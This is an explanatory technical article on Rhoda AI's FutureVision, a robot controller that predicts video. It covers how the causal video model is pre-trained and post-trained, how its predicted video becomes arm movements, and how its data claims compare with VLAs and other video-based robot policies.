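# How Rhoda AI's FutureVision controls robots by predicting video

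## What FutureVision is and the shortage of robot data behind it

FutureVision is a system that controls robots by predicting video. Rhoda AI, a company in Palo Alto, California, unveiled it on 10 March 2026 after working without publicity for 18 months. One neural network uses the footage recorded so far by a robot's cameras to generate a short video of the next moments, in which the robot continues its task. A second network works out the arm movements that would produce what the video shows. The robot makes those movements, and the cycle repeats with new camera images.

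FutureVision is Rhoda's name for the product, the model that runs its robots today and that it expects to license later to partners with other robots and software. The underlying architecture, called the Direct Video-Action model, or DVA, pairs a video predictor with a translator from video to movement. Premji Invest led the $450 million funding round that Rhoda announced the same day, at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rhoda AI raises $450M to build foundational robotics models* (2026).

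Rhoda aims to automate factory and warehouse jobs that ordinary industrial robots can't do. Those robots follow pre-programmed paths, so they fail when parts arrive in a different place, layouts change or unfamiliar objects appear. In the interview *Rhoda AI*, co-founder Andrew Wooten told John Koetsier that the company currently runs its model on industrial arms it buys from another manufacturer. It is also building a robot of its own, roughly a human torso and arms on wheels.

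### How robots learn from demonstrations

A policy is the rule or model that maps what a robot observes to what it does. In an ordinary factory robot, the policy is little more than a path that an engineer programmed. A learned policy is a neural network that takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs the next movement.

Most learned policies start from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely through a task while a computer records the images and joint positions. As Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot*, the network then predicts the next action from the data at one instant, and the training procedure adjusts the network to shrink the difference between that prediction and what the operator did. Roboticists call this behavioural cloning. Its great advantage is that the data match the robot's abilities, since the same robot produced them. But collecting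 the data requires buying the robot and paying an operator. The operator often can't feel what the gripper is touching, which lowers the quality of delicate work, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training.

Language-model developers avoided most of this labour by splitting training into two stages. Pre-training uses broad data that already exist, such as text from the internet. Post-training then uses a much smaller set of examples suited to a particular job. A chatbot learns grammar and general knowledge in pre-training, and how to behave as an assistant in post-training.

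The vision-language-action model, or VLA, applies that recipe to robots. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* defines it as a policy that adapts a vision-language model, a network already trained on images or video paired with text, to output actions. Google built the first VLA, RT-2, in 2023. Lee (2026) describes how it worked in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. Google's software sent the model a camera image and asked what action the robot should take to move the Coke can to Taylor Swift. The model returned a string of eight numbers. Three gave a target position for the gripper, three gave its rotation, and the last set how far it should open. After the arm moved a few inches, the software sent the same question with a new image, and the cycle repeated, sometimes dozens of times for one task.

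The Taylor Swift in that question was a framed photograph on a counter, next to pictures of Snoop Dogg and Tom Cruise. The robot moved the can to her picture, although she did not appear in any of its robot data, because RT-2 had learned her face from the web. The robot data, which taught it how to move, was much more expensive to collect. Google had bought 13 robots, built three test kitchens, and over 17 months had people teleoperate the robots through more than 130,000 attempts at tasks such as picking things up and opening drawers.

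### How little robot data there is

Potter cites an estimate that about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of usable text exist, and finds no comparable public stock of robot data. People wrote the text for their own reasons, and AI companies later collected it. Almost nobody records the joint angles of an arm folding a towel except to train a robot.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read and view the training data for a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperated robot dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year of recording.

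Robot datasets have grown quickly, though from a tiny base. Karl Pertsch, a researcher at Berkeley and Stanford, recalls in IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* that around 2023 the largest datasets used in research held a few tens of hours. Open X, which pooled data from many laboratories, raised that to about 2,000 hours. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* then reported 270,000 hours of manipulation data from homes, warehouses and workplaces, and its *GEN-1* reported half a million hours in April 2026. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company, used more than 100,000 hours.

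Most of that growth did not come from teleoperation. The Ars Technica story *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* explains that Generalist's recordings come from "data hands", pincers that people wear while they do manual work. Xiaomi used UMI devices, which are handheld grippers. Both methods record without a robot, which makes an hour of data much cheaper, but a person still has to wear or hold the device and do the work.

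Robot data is still scarce compared with text, but it is much less certain that this scarcity is what holds robots back. Generalist put one passage of its GEN-0 announcement under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The company's half a million hours amount to about 57 years of continuous recording, so Goldberg's figure of one year is badly out of date if hours from wearable devices count. Generalist added some 230,000 of those hours between November 2025 and April 2026. At that pace, collecting 100,000 years of data would still take around 1,600 years. But the pace may keep rising, and nobody has shown that a capable robot needs anything like as much data as a language model.

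Simulation is one way to get data without recording people. The robotics company Figure used millions of simulated attempts to train a virtual copy of its humanoid to walk, and the physical robot could then walk too, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything*. Handling objects is harder to simulate. Goldberg points out that grasping depends on tiny deformations and on friction that varies with microscopic features of a surface, and that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

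The remaining source is video. YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of it by Goldberg's count, roughly 600 times Generalist's half-million hours, and much of it shows people cooking, stacking and folding. Goldberg was still pessimistic about using it, because video doesn't record joint angles or motor commands. Nor does Goldberg expect computer vision to be able to recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat images in the foreseeable future.

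### Rhoda's diagnosis

Rhoda's approach responds to a weakness it sees in VLAs. Wooten told Koetsier that internet pre-training teaches a VLA to reason in language but not about the physical world. Such a model may recognise a bottle and still fumble the grasp, because it has learned about grasping only from the robot data in post-training. Developers respond by collecting more robot data, but Wooten thinks this will never reach the scale of the internet. Jagdeep Singh, the chief executive, told Bloomberg, in an example SiliconANGLE repeats, that a model trained only on teleoperation might fail if a phone is turned to a different angle.

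This is a competitor's account of a rival technology. It fits RT-2 fairly well, since RT-2 learned the face from the web and the motion from teleoperators. It fits newer VLAs less well, because some also train on video of human hands at work, and their makers have results of their own to counter it. Yilun Du, a computer scientist at Harvard, shares Rhoda's view, saying in Kempner Institute's *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination* that language holds "little direct information about how the physical world behaves". Du's group also builds robot models from video, so it is betting on a similar approach.

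Rhoda's way around the shortage came from Eric Chan, its chief scientist, who had worked on generating 3D scenes. Other researchers in that field built their training data in simulation or captured it with special cameras. Chan found a way to learn from ordinary images, which are in practically unlimited supply. Rhoda applies the same idea to robots. It pre-trains a model to predict future video using hundreds of millions of internet videos, then post-trains it on robot data. Rhoda says a new task often takes as little as ten hours of teleoperation data. The web videos don't need joint angles because the model only has to predict what happens next on screen at that stage. Pre-training therefore avoids the problem Goldberg raised, but the robot still needs precise movements, which Rhoda has to recover from the video its model generates.

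Rhoda AI's *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners* (2026), the company's research post on the DVA, argues that video exists at a scale orders of magnitude beyond any robot dataset. That is true of all the video in existence, but the amount Rhoda has used appears more modest. A RoboPapers podcast episode of the same title, with three Rhoda researchers, puts it at "hundreds of years". If that means 300 years, it is about five times what Generalist had recorded by April 2026, and Generalist's recordings come with a record of the hand movements. The case for web video therefore rests partly on its variety and on how much more of it Rhoda could use.

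### One pass through the loop

Suppose the robot has to pick up a cup. The video model receives the latest camera frames along with earlier ones, the robot's joint positions and perhaps a written instruction. It generates about half a second of future video, in which the gripper moves closer to the cup. A second network, the inverse dynamics model, infers the arm movements that would produce those frames, and the arm carries them out. If someone nudges the cup two centimetres to the left while the arm is moving, new camera frames show the change, and in the next prediction the gripper heads for the new spot. Each cycle takes a few hundred milliseconds, so at 300 milliseconds a three-second reach would involve about ten predictions.

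Engineers call this closed-loop control: the system observes the result of each action and corrects the next one. An open-loop system carries out a plan without checking the results. RT-2, a VLA, also received a new image before every movement, so the contrast with open-loop approaches in Rhoda AI's press release doesn't distinguish the DVA from VLAs. The DVA differs in how it gets from image to movement. RT-2 turned images directly into strings of numbers for the robot's movements, and it had learned to produce those strings only from robot data. FutureVision generates a video first, which the model practised doing on data from the web. If Rhoda is right about VLAs, this step lets internet data improve how a robot moves, as well as what it recognises.

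### Where the public facts come from

Nearly everything public about FutureVision comes from Rhoda. The main documents are the press release and the research post, both from March 2026. Interviews with Rhoda's staff add detail: Wooten's with Koetsier, the RoboPapers episode with Chan, Tongzhou Mu and Changan Chen, and a podcast with Chan that Oitzman (2026) introduces in *Why traditional robotics data collection is obsolete and what replaces it*. Trade coverage of the launch adds little. The Robot Report's *Rhoda AI exits stealth with $450M to train robots from video* (2026) follows the press release closely, adding "Rhoda said" and "Rhoda claimed" in several places. The two outsiders who praise the technology in the release, Jens Wiese of Leitmotif and Sandesh Patnam of Premji Invest, are both from firms that have invested in Rhoda. The release doesn't give the model's size, list the training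 videos or include a test by an independent laboratory.

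## Pre-training a model to predict the next moments of a video

During pre-training, FutureVision's video model receives the beginning of a web video and must generate what comes next. Nobody needs to label objects or actions, because the rest of the video is the right answer.

### What the videos contain

Little of the footage shows robots. TBPN Digest's *Rhoda AI emerges from stealth with 450m Series A* (2026), which summarises an interview with Singh, mentions waves on a beach. In theory, the model learns general physics from everything it has to predict. To continue a video of waves, it must represent that water falls back after it rises. Predicting kitchen videos requires more knowledge that a robot can use, such as that a cup stays where it is until something pushes it and that a towel bends where a hand lifts it. It is unclear how much learning to predict waves helps a robot handle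 a cup, and only robot experiments can settle this.

The Robot Report cites hundreds of millions of videos, and Rhoda AI's podcast interview cites hundreds of years of footage. Together, these figures give a rough guess at the length of the clips. If "hundreds" means 300 in both cases, the average clip lasts about 32 seconds. But 200 years spread over 900 million clips would make the average seven seconds, and 900 years over 200 million clips would make it more than two minutes. The difference matters because a model can't learn to use a minute of history from a seven-second clip.

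Web video also needs a lot of cleaning. *Conditional Residual Prediction* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how data was prepared for a smaller video model at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and at Tencent. Software split each video at every cut, since the frames before a cut are almost no help in predicting the frames after it. It also removed duplicates, balanced the subjects and discarded clips that were blurred, ugly or nearly motionless. A vision-language model then wrote captions. This produced about 15 million clips of five to six seconds each, or about two and a half years of footage, for a model with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

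Rhoda's collection is probably around a hundred times larger. The company hasn't published a list of the videos, the model's size or its code, so outsiders can't tell what share of the footage shows hands manipulating objects. Nor can they retrain the model to find out how much of its ability comes from the data and how much from the training method.

### Learning to remove noise

Suppose a video stops with a ball balanced on the edge of a table, where it may roll left or right. A network that had to output the single picture with the smallest average error would blend the two outcomes and show a faint ball on each side. A diffusion model avoids this by starting from random noise and removing it step by step until a picture remains. One sample of noise can lead to a sharp ball on the left and another to a sharp ball on the right.

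Training runs the process the other way. Take a clean frame *x*, random noise *ε* of the same size and a noise level *s* between 0 and 1, and mix them:

z = (1 − s)·x + s·ε

At *s* = 0 the mixture is the clean frame, and at *s* = 1 it is pure noise. The network *f* receives *z* and *s* and has to output the difference between the noise and the frame, ε − x. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity small:

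loss = average of ‖f(z, s) − (ε − x)‖²

That is useful because subtracting *s* times the output from the mixture recovers the original. Suppose a pixel's brightness is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and the noise level *s* is 0.5. The mixture is then 0.2, and the right output is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Subtracting 0.5 × −1.2 from the mixture gives 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, the original brightness. A real network's output is inaccurate when its input is nearly all noise, so the generator moves only a little way at a time and runs the network again after each step. Zheng and colleagues use 50 steps.

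To predict video, the network also needs the past. With the frames numbered x₁, x₂ and so on, the loss for frame *i* becomes:

loss = average of ‖f(zᵢ, sᵢ, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) − (εᵢ − xᵢ)‖²

The network now removes the noise from frame *i* with all the earlier frames in front of it, so it learns which next frames are likely given that history. Chaining these predictions yields a probability for the whole video:

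p(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The "frames" in these formulas are usually compressed grids of numbers rather than pixels. A separate network compresses the video first, often packing four frames into one grid, and the diffusion model predicts several grids together as a block.

### Causal models and whole-clip models

Most video generators don't follow that chain. They start with noise in every frame of a clip and remove it from all the frames together. Researchers call these models bidirectional because information flows from later frames to earlier ones as well as forwards. This works well for making short films, since the beginning of a clip can be made to fit its end. But a robot's future frames haven't happened yet, so it needs a causal model, in which each frame depends only on earlier ones.

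Developers can make a causal model with less training by converting an existing whole-clip model. *ABot-World-0* (2026), which describes an interactive video generator, gives the usual reasoning: a causal model that starts from a whole-clip model's trained weights keeps what that model learned about appearance and motion, and only has to learn to work without future frames. Many developers also use distillation, training the new model to match the outputs of the old one, called the teacher.

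Rhoda trains its model from scratch instead. One argument for this comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), who point out in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* that robot developers often convert a model using scarce robot data, which may erode the broad knowledge it gained from the web. Zheng and colleagues describe a different problem with distillation. The teacher can use future frames that the student will never have, so the student learns to imitate outputs it lacks the information to produce. Developers also have to wait for a better teacher before they can improve the student.

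The measurements are less one-sided than these arguments. Zheng's team trained a causal and a whole-clip model of the same size on the same 4 million clips. On VBench, a standard test of generated video, the whole-clip model scored 77.28 and the causal one 71.14. The team later closed the gap by changing the causal model, so causality doesn't seem to rule out good video. But their full-scale causal model, which started from an image generator and never used a whole-clip video model, scored 82.78, below the 84.87 of the best converted model in their comparison. They attribute most of this difference to the converted models' larger training budgets.

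Converting a ready-made video generator can also work very well for robots. In *OpenWAM*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained one such generator, Wan2.2-5B, causally on more than 10,000 hours of video. Success on LIBERO-Long, a set of long tasks in simulation, rose from 68.4% to 97.8%. This shows that a robot developer can reach a high success rate on these tasks without training a video model from scratch. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the extra video from that of the causal training. It also doesn't show how a model trained from scratch would have performed, because the team always started from Wan2.2-5B.

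### Getting more training out of a long history

Rhoda wants its model to use a long stretch of past video so that a robot can remember what it has already done. Processing long histories takes a lot of computation, and the obvious way to train on them is wasteful. The developer would feed the network a long history, have it predict the next few frames and compute the loss on those frames alone. With a history of 240 frames, for example, divided into 30 blocks of 8, the network would process all 240 frames to learn from its errors on 8, then start again with another video.

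*Diffusion Forcing* (Chen, Marti Monso et al., 2024) removes that waste by adding noise to every frame of a video, with a separate random noise level for each, and training the network to clean all of them. Every frame counts towards the loss and also serves as history for the frames after it. In the formula above, a noisy history, z₁ … zᵢ₋₁, replaces the clean one, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁.

Rhoda rejects this method because it trains the network almost entirely on histories that contain noisy frames, whereas a robot's cameras supply a clean history. If each frame's noise level is drawn at random from 1,000 values, a frame has no noise about once in a thousand draws. Even if the lowest 5% of noise levels count as clean, the chance that ten frames in a row are clean is 0.05 to the tenth power, about 10⁻¹³, or one in ten trillion. For 240 frames, it is about 10⁻³¹².

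Chen and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, their training method improves the model for every combination of noise levels at once, including the one with no noise. But those conditions require a network flexible enough to handle every combination well, and a real network has to divide its capacity among them. *Causality in Video Diffusers is Separable from Denoising* (2026) also criticizes the mismatch between noisy training and clean use. Keeping some noise in the history when using the model would reduce the mismatch, but it would also remove detail that may matter, such as the exact position of a gripper finger. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on clean histories usually beat Diffusion Forcing, and they found the same in their own experiments.

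Diffusion Forcing still has strengths. Chen's team, which included Yilun Du, trained small networks on video from Minecraft and a maze game. Their model continued a video for 1,000 frames, far beyond the length of the training clips, while the output of a model trained on clean histories soon degraded. They also taught a robot arm to swap an apple and an orange using a third slot. Halfway through, the camera image alone doesn't show which fruit should move next, so the policy has to remember where they started. It succeeded 80% of the time. When the researchers added visual distractions or covered the camera, success fell only to 76%, because they could tell the model to treat those images as noisy. A model that predicted each frame from a supposedly clean past managed 48%, because it had no way to discount the bad images. This was one task with a small network, but factory lenses get dirty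 and people walk in front of cameras, so the same weakness could matter to Rhoda.

### Context amortization

Rhoda's own method, context amortization, predicts the future at every position along a clean history. The name refers to spreading the computation needed to process one long history over many predictions.

The difficulty is that each block has to play two parts. As a target it must be noisy, or the network would have nothing to remove. As history for later blocks it must be clean. Language models don't have this problem, because a word can be the answer at one position and part of the input at the next without any change. For video, the solution is to use two copies. *ForgeWM* (2026), which describes a model that generates game video in response to a player's controls, spells out a procedure that fits Rhoda's description:

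1. Compress a video and divide it into blocks.
2. Keep one copy clean. Make a second copy and add noise to it, with a random noise level for each block.
3. Feed both copies to the network together, with a mask that controls which blocks can use information from which others. Noisy block 12 can draw on itself and on clean blocks 1 to 11. It can't draw on clean block 12, which would give away the answer, or on anything later.
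4. Compute the loss on all the noisy blocks and adjust the network once.

In the illustrative example, the network predicts block 2 from block 1, block 3 from blocks 1 and 2, and so on up to block 31 from the first 30. It makes 30 predictions of 8 frames each, so the loss covers 240 frames instead of 8. The network processes 30 clean and 30 noisy blocks, while the wasteful method processes 30 clean blocks and one noisy one, so it gets about 15 times as much training signal per block processed. The benefit is slightly smaller than that because the model learns less from 30 predictions on one video than from 30 predictions on different videos. However, it learns to predict from short histories as well as long ones, which it will need to do whenever a robot has just started work.

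Based on this description, context amortization is very close to teacher forcing, which means training a model to predict each step from the true earlier steps rather than from its own output. Zheng and colleagues present a teacher-forcing loss at every position as the normal way to train a causal video model. Rhoda's version may contain refinements visible only in its code, but the principle was not new in March 2026.

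Teacher forcing also has a well-documented weakness. The model trains on real past frames, so it does badly when it has to continue from its own imperfect ones. Zheng's team measured this with an automatic score for image quality. When their basic causal model received real history, the score barely changed over a five-second clip, from 0.824 in the first block to 0.822 in the twentieth. When the model had to continue from its own frames, the twentieth block scored 0.592.

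A robot mostly avoids this mismatch because its cameras keep supplying real frames. Li, Zhang and colleagues make this argument in *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* for their robot model LingBot-VA, which they trained with the same kind of mask. They argue that teacher forcing causes a mismatch between training and use in pure video generation, but not in robot control. The argument seems right for FutureVision as long as the model predicts about half a second before new images arrive. It gets weaker if the model has to predict several seconds ahead, or if the real images are poor. When Zheng's team randomly corrupted some frames of a real history, image quality fell by 0.089.

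The remedy keeps the clean history but limits how the network can use it. The network first predicts a block without any history, then uses the history only to correct that prediction. This cut the drop in quality from corrupted frames to 0.020. A second change, compressing each frame separately so that errors couldn't spread through the compression, made the drop too small to measure. The experiment also showed that training loss can be a misleading way to judge such models. The versions without the restriction reached the lowest training loss but produced the worst videos, because they relied on a perfect history and did badly when it contained errors.

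A model trained to predict only the next block can take another shortcut. Because neighbouring blocks look very similar, it can score well by copying the last one with small changes, as Zhang and colleagues observe. They therefore train their model to predict several future blocks at once, which forces it to represent where things are going.

### Key-value caching

Causal models have a practical advantage on a robot because they can store most of their computation on past frames and reuse it. These models are transformers, networks that process video in small pieces and pass information between them through a mechanism called attention. For each piece, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The query describes which information is relevant to the piece, the key describes which information the piece contains, and the value holds that information. The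 network compares a new piece's query with the keys of earlier pieces, then combines the earlier pieces' values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query better.

In a causal model, later frames can't change the keys and values of earlier ones, so the computer can calculate them once and keep them in memory. Engineers call this key-value caching. A whole-clip model can't do this because its earlier frames depend on later ones, so each new frame would change the results for all the others.

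The cache greatly reduces computation because diffusion needs many steps per prediction. Suppose a robot has 30 blocks of history and removes noise from the next block in 10 steps. Without a cache, the network processes 31 blocks at each step, or 310 in all. With a cache, it processes only the new block at each step, plus one more block when the real images arrive and join the history, or 11 in all. The network still has to read all the stored keys and values at every step, so a longer history takes more time and memory, but far less than without a cache.

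A clean history helps here too, because its keys and values don't change with the amount of noise left in the block being generated. In LingBot-VA, Li and colleagues also replace the predicted frames in the cache with camera frames after each robot movement, so a wrong prediction doesn't stay in the model's memory.

### Whether Rhoda was first

In March 2026 Rhoda claimed to be the first to pre-train a causal video model from scratch for robot control. Others had done each part of this before. Zheng and colleagues list three earlier general-purpose causal video models that were not adapted from a whole-clip video model: NOVA, Pyramid Flow and MAGI-1. None of them was a robot model. Pyramid Flow started from an image generator, and NOVA from an image model that its developers had trained themselves, so those two were not strictly trained from scratch.

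Causal video models for robots also existed. *Vidarc* (2025) described one in December 2025, with noise-free past frames and closed-loop control. LingBot-VA followed in January 2026, two months before Rhoda's announcement, in an early version of *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026). Both were converted from existing models: Vidarc from a video generator, and LingBot-VA's video network from Wan2.2-5B. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained a causal model for a robot arm without converting an existing model, but they used recordings of the arm and mentioned pre-training on unlabelled video only as a future possibility.

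Rhoda's claim holds despite all of these if "pre-train" means training on web video. GR-2, a robot model that ByteDance introduced in 2024, is harder to reconcile with the claim. In the blog post *Robotics has a scaling law*, Li describes GR-2 as predicting video frames one at a time. That makes it an earlier candidate, although predicting frame by frame doesn't mean it was trained from scratch.

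So the claim is plausible if read narrowly but doubtful if read broadly. In any case, a rival soon made the same choice. In July 2026 the Chinese company Robbyant presented LingBot-VA 2.0, the system described in Zhang and colleagues' paper. It replaced the first version's converted video network with a causal one trained from scratch on web images and video. Robbyant switched even though it already had a working converted model, which supports Rhoda's choice better than being first does.

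### Physical errors in generated video

A predicted video can look convincing and still get the contact between hand and object wrong, which is the part a robot needs. Fingers may close beside a handle, or a cup may slide before anything touches it. The training loss does little to discourage such errors because it averages over the whole image. If the fingers and the point of contact fill 1% of the image, a model can predict them badly and still have a low loss because it predicts the table, wall and lighting well.

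*Vidarc* reports that video diffusion models inaccurately reproduce the parts of a scene that matter to a robot, and it uses a loss that gives those regions more weight. Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the earlier compression step, because the usual compressors aim to preserve appearance and retain little about physical structure. They trained a compressor to match both the pixels and the features of an image-recognition model. They also argue that ordinary video prediction doesn't teach a model how actions change the world, which challenges the idea that watching enough video is sufficient. So they have the model infer a compact description of what changed between frames and predict it along with the video.

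Generated video can still be useful to a robot. The Kempner Institute's *Large Video Planner* describes a model that plans tasks, including multi-stage ones, by generating a video for a robot to follow. Robots that followed its videos could scoop coffee beans and tear off clear tape, although neither task was in the training data. They consistently did better than VLAs on such unfamiliar tasks.

FutureVision's task is easier in one respect, because it generates only a fraction of a second of video before getting new camera images, so errors can't accumulate over a long prediction. But the new images may arrive too late to prevent mistakes when the gripper touches an object. If the predicted gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left, the real one may knock the cup over before the next images arrive, and even a correct prediction will then start with the cup on its side.

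## How a predicted video becomes a decision

If a web-trained video model receives footage of a robot arm hanging above a cup, it may continue the video with the arm staying still, a person taking the cup or the camera panning away. All three are reasonable predictions because web video contains plenty of each, but none completes the robot's task. Rhoda post-trains the model so that it is likely to predict the arm doing the task.

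### Making the wanted future likely

Operators first steer the robot through a job many times. Rhoda then continues training the video model on the recordings, an approach that Rhoda AI's research post describes as reformulating robot policies as video generation. The objective stays the same as in pre-training: remove the noise from the next frames, given the earlier ones. Only the footage changes, along with some extra inputs. If *q* stands for the robot's joint readings and *c* for a written instruction, the loss for frame *i* becomes:

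loss = average of ‖f(zᵢ, sᵢ, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, q, c) − (εᵢ − xᵢ)‖²

If the arm picks up the cup in every one of several hundred recordings, the model learns to predict that this arm will pick up a cup when it is above one. Generating a likely video then amounts to deciding what to do. The system doesn't need a separate description of the goal or a score for reaching it.

This is behavioural cloning with video frames in place of motor commands, and it has the same weaknesses. If the operators hesitate before a difficult grasp, the model will predict hesitation. If they never drop a cup, the recordings won't show how to recover from a drop. Pre-training may help here, because people in web videos often pick up things they have dropped, but the model would have to transfer that knowledge from human hands to a gripper.

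The joint readings help when the cameras don't show the whole arm, for instance when the arm blocks the view of its own gripper. *Cosmos Policy* (2026) describes one way to supply them, used in a robot policy that researchers at NVIDIA and Stanford built from a ready-made video generator. The software rescales the joint angles to numbers between −1 and 1, then copies them until they fill a grid the size of a compressed camera image. It inserts this grid among the real images, so the video network can process the joint angles without being redesigned.

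A written instruction matters when the same scene allows several jobs. A robot that does only one job hardly needs one, since every recording shows that job. Wooten told Koetsier that a separate language model would handle conversation with people and break their requests into short commands, such as moving left and picking up a tennis ball. Each command would then influence the predicted video. Wooten said Rhoda would "likely" do this, so it may not have been running at the time.

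Instructions can also steer a video model towards tasks that are missing from its training data, though much less reliably. To test its Large Video Planner, the Kempner Institute collected 100 descriptions from outsiders of tasks in their own surroundings, such as pulling out a tissue or opening an outdoor gate. The planner's videos showed a completed task 59.3% of the time, against 39.3% for the next-best model. About four in ten of its plans therefore failed before a robot tried to follow them. A factory robot would need a much higher success rate, which is a good reason to post-train the model on the actual job.

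### Visual foresight and planning by search

In its press release, Rhoda AI calls its approach "video-predictive control". The name resembles model-predictive control, an established engineering method in which a controller predicts the results of many possible actions and carries out the best. Video models have controlled robots in this way since at least 2016, when Finn and Levine taught robot arms to push objects around a table (*Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion*).

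Those robots collected their training data without human demonstrations. Ten arms made 50,000 pushes in bins of objects, moving to randomly chosen positions while a camera recorded the results. The researchers trained a network on the images and commands to predict what the camera would see if the arm moved in a particular way.

To give the robot a task, a user marked a pixel on an object and another pixel where it should end up. The controller then worked as follows:

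1. Draw a batch of random command sequences.
2. For each sequence, predict where the marked pixel would move.
3. Keep the sequences most likely to bring the pixel to its goal, draw a new batch similar to them, and repeat.
4. Carry out the first command of the best sequence, take a new image and start again.

For step 2, the network produced a map *F* for each moment, giving the probability that a pixel would move from any position to any other. Starting with a probability of 1 at the marked pixel, *P₀*, the controller applied one map after another:

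Pₖ₊₁ = Fₖ · Pₖ

The system checked the probability at the goal after each push's last command and chose the push with the highest. If three pushes gave 10%, 60% and 30%, it chose the second.

FutureVision also takes new images and predicts again, but the published description of the DVA has no step that compares candidate actions. Finn and Levine's network estimates p(future | past, actions), so a controller can compare the predicted results of moving the arm left or right. A DVA's video model estimates p(future | past), and the system then derives the actions from the predicted video. The DVA therefore needs recordings of people doing the job well, whereas visual foresight could learn from random pushing and be given its goal later.

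Search can find a movement nobody demonstrated, but it needs a way to score outcomes, and marking a pixel is a poor way to describe folding a shirt. Search also multiplies the computation. Wooten told Koetsier that Rhoda's model generates video twice as fast as real time, so half a second of video takes about a quarter of a second. A controller that compared 40 candidates in each of three rounds would need 120 half-second videos per decision, or 30 seconds of computing on the same hardware.

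A search can also select movements that work only in the model's mistaken predictions. If a model wrongly predicts that a cup will follow the gripper without being grasped, a controller that searches for the easiest way to move the cup may skip the grasp. Imitation partly protects against this because it keeps the robot close to movements that worked for the operators.

Rhoda may later add a search through possible predictions. Wooten described making one prediction at a time as the baseline and compared it to doing a task subconsciously. For a puzzle, he said, the model could generate a tree of possible solutions, feeding each prediction back in to look up to 30 seconds ahead. The robot could then follow a branch that solves the puzzle. He doubted that predicting a human operator's movements that far ahead would be useful in ordinary work.

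### What happens when a video model does search

*Cosmos Policy* shows the benefits and drawbacks of adding a search to a modern video model. Its network generates a two-second movement, the camera images expected at the end of it, and a value that estimates how likely the task is to succeed from there. The robot can carry out the movement directly, as FutureVision does, or first compare several proposed movements.

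In the second mode, the network proposes several movements. For each movement, it predicts the resulting images three times and estimates the value five times per prediction, giving 15 estimates. The software checks whether most of the estimates indicate success or failure and averages only those in the majority. For example, if nine estimates are 0.9 and six are 0.1, the movement scores 0.9, whereas a plain average would be 0.58. The robot then carries out the movement with the highest score.

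The researchers couldn't make this work well with demonstrations alone. Demonstrations are almost all successes, so the training data included few examples of what happens after a bad movement. In one case, the model predicted that the gripper would keep hold of the slider on a ziploc bag when the real gripper lost it. The researchers therefore trained a second copy of the model on 648 recorded attempts by various policies, including failures. The original model proposed movements, and the second copy evaluated them.

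On two difficult tasks, collecting scattered candies and putting candy into a ziploc bag, the search raised the average score by 12.5 points. These trials started from especially hard positions, so the gain may be smaller in easier conditions. Estimating the value directly from the proposed movement, without predicting images, worked less well. That suggests predicting the future helped the robot choose, at least with so few recorded attempts to learn from.

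The search took about five seconds for each two-second movement. A robot that waited for it would stand still for about 70% of its working time and wouldn't react if somebody moved the bag during a movement. FutureVision makes a new prediction every few hundred milliseconds, so adding this search to every cycle would defeat much of the purpose of its design. Searching only at the start of a job or when the robot gets stuck would make more sense.

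The humanoid maker 1X has tried a simpler search on a system much closer to Rhoda's. Its model, which 1X presented in January 2026, also generates a video and uses an inverse dynamics model to infer the actions from it. According to RoboHorizon's *1X's NEO Robot Learns by Watching Videos, Not Tedious Training* (2026), the robot pulled a tissue from a box in 30% of attempts when it followed a single generated video, and in 45% when the system generated eight videos and a person picked the best.

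That gain is useful but surprisingly small. If the eight videos had succeeded or failed independently and the person had always recognised a good one, the success rate would have been 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. The videos may have tended to share the same mistake, or many failures may have been invisible in the video because they arose only when the robot turned it into motion. Either explanation would also limit Wooten's tree of predictions. And if Rhoda post-trains mostly on successful demonstrations, its model may predict success too often, as the first copy of Cosmos Policy did, so a branch in which the robot solves the puzzle may not work in reality.

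### How much robot data a new task needs

The amount of data Rhoda AI says it needs for a new task varies. Its press release gives "as little as ten hours of teleoperation data", and Wooten told Koetsier that eight to ten hours are enough for fairly complicated tasks. The RoboPapers episode with Rhoda AI's researchers gives "as little as 20 hours of in-domain data". These figures can all be true, since tasks differ and "as little as" describes the best case.

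They count only the robot recordings for the new task, not the hundreds of years of web video, and it is unclear whether they include recordings of the same robot doing other jobs. The inverse dynamics model also needs data, though it can use some of the same data for different tasks.

Koetsier's headline, "1000X less training data required?", comes from comparing about ten hours of data with more than 10,000 for VLAs. Wooten said that some VLAs needed on the order of 10,000 hours to learn a fairly simple task. That is a reasonable order of magnitude for all the robot data used to train a large VLA, but developers collect most of it once, before they know which tasks a customer will want. Adding a task to a finished VLA takes far less data. *Cosmos Policy* reports adapting three existing VLAs with only 15 to 80 demonstrations per task.

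| System | Data before the new task | Robot data for the new task |
|---|---|---|
| FutureVision | Hundreds of years of web video; amount of other robot data unclear | 10 to 20 hours at best |
| VLAs in the Cosmos Policy experiments | Images and text, then large robot datasets | 15 to 80 demonstrations |
| Cosmos Policy | Millions of videos | The same 15 to 80 demonstrations |

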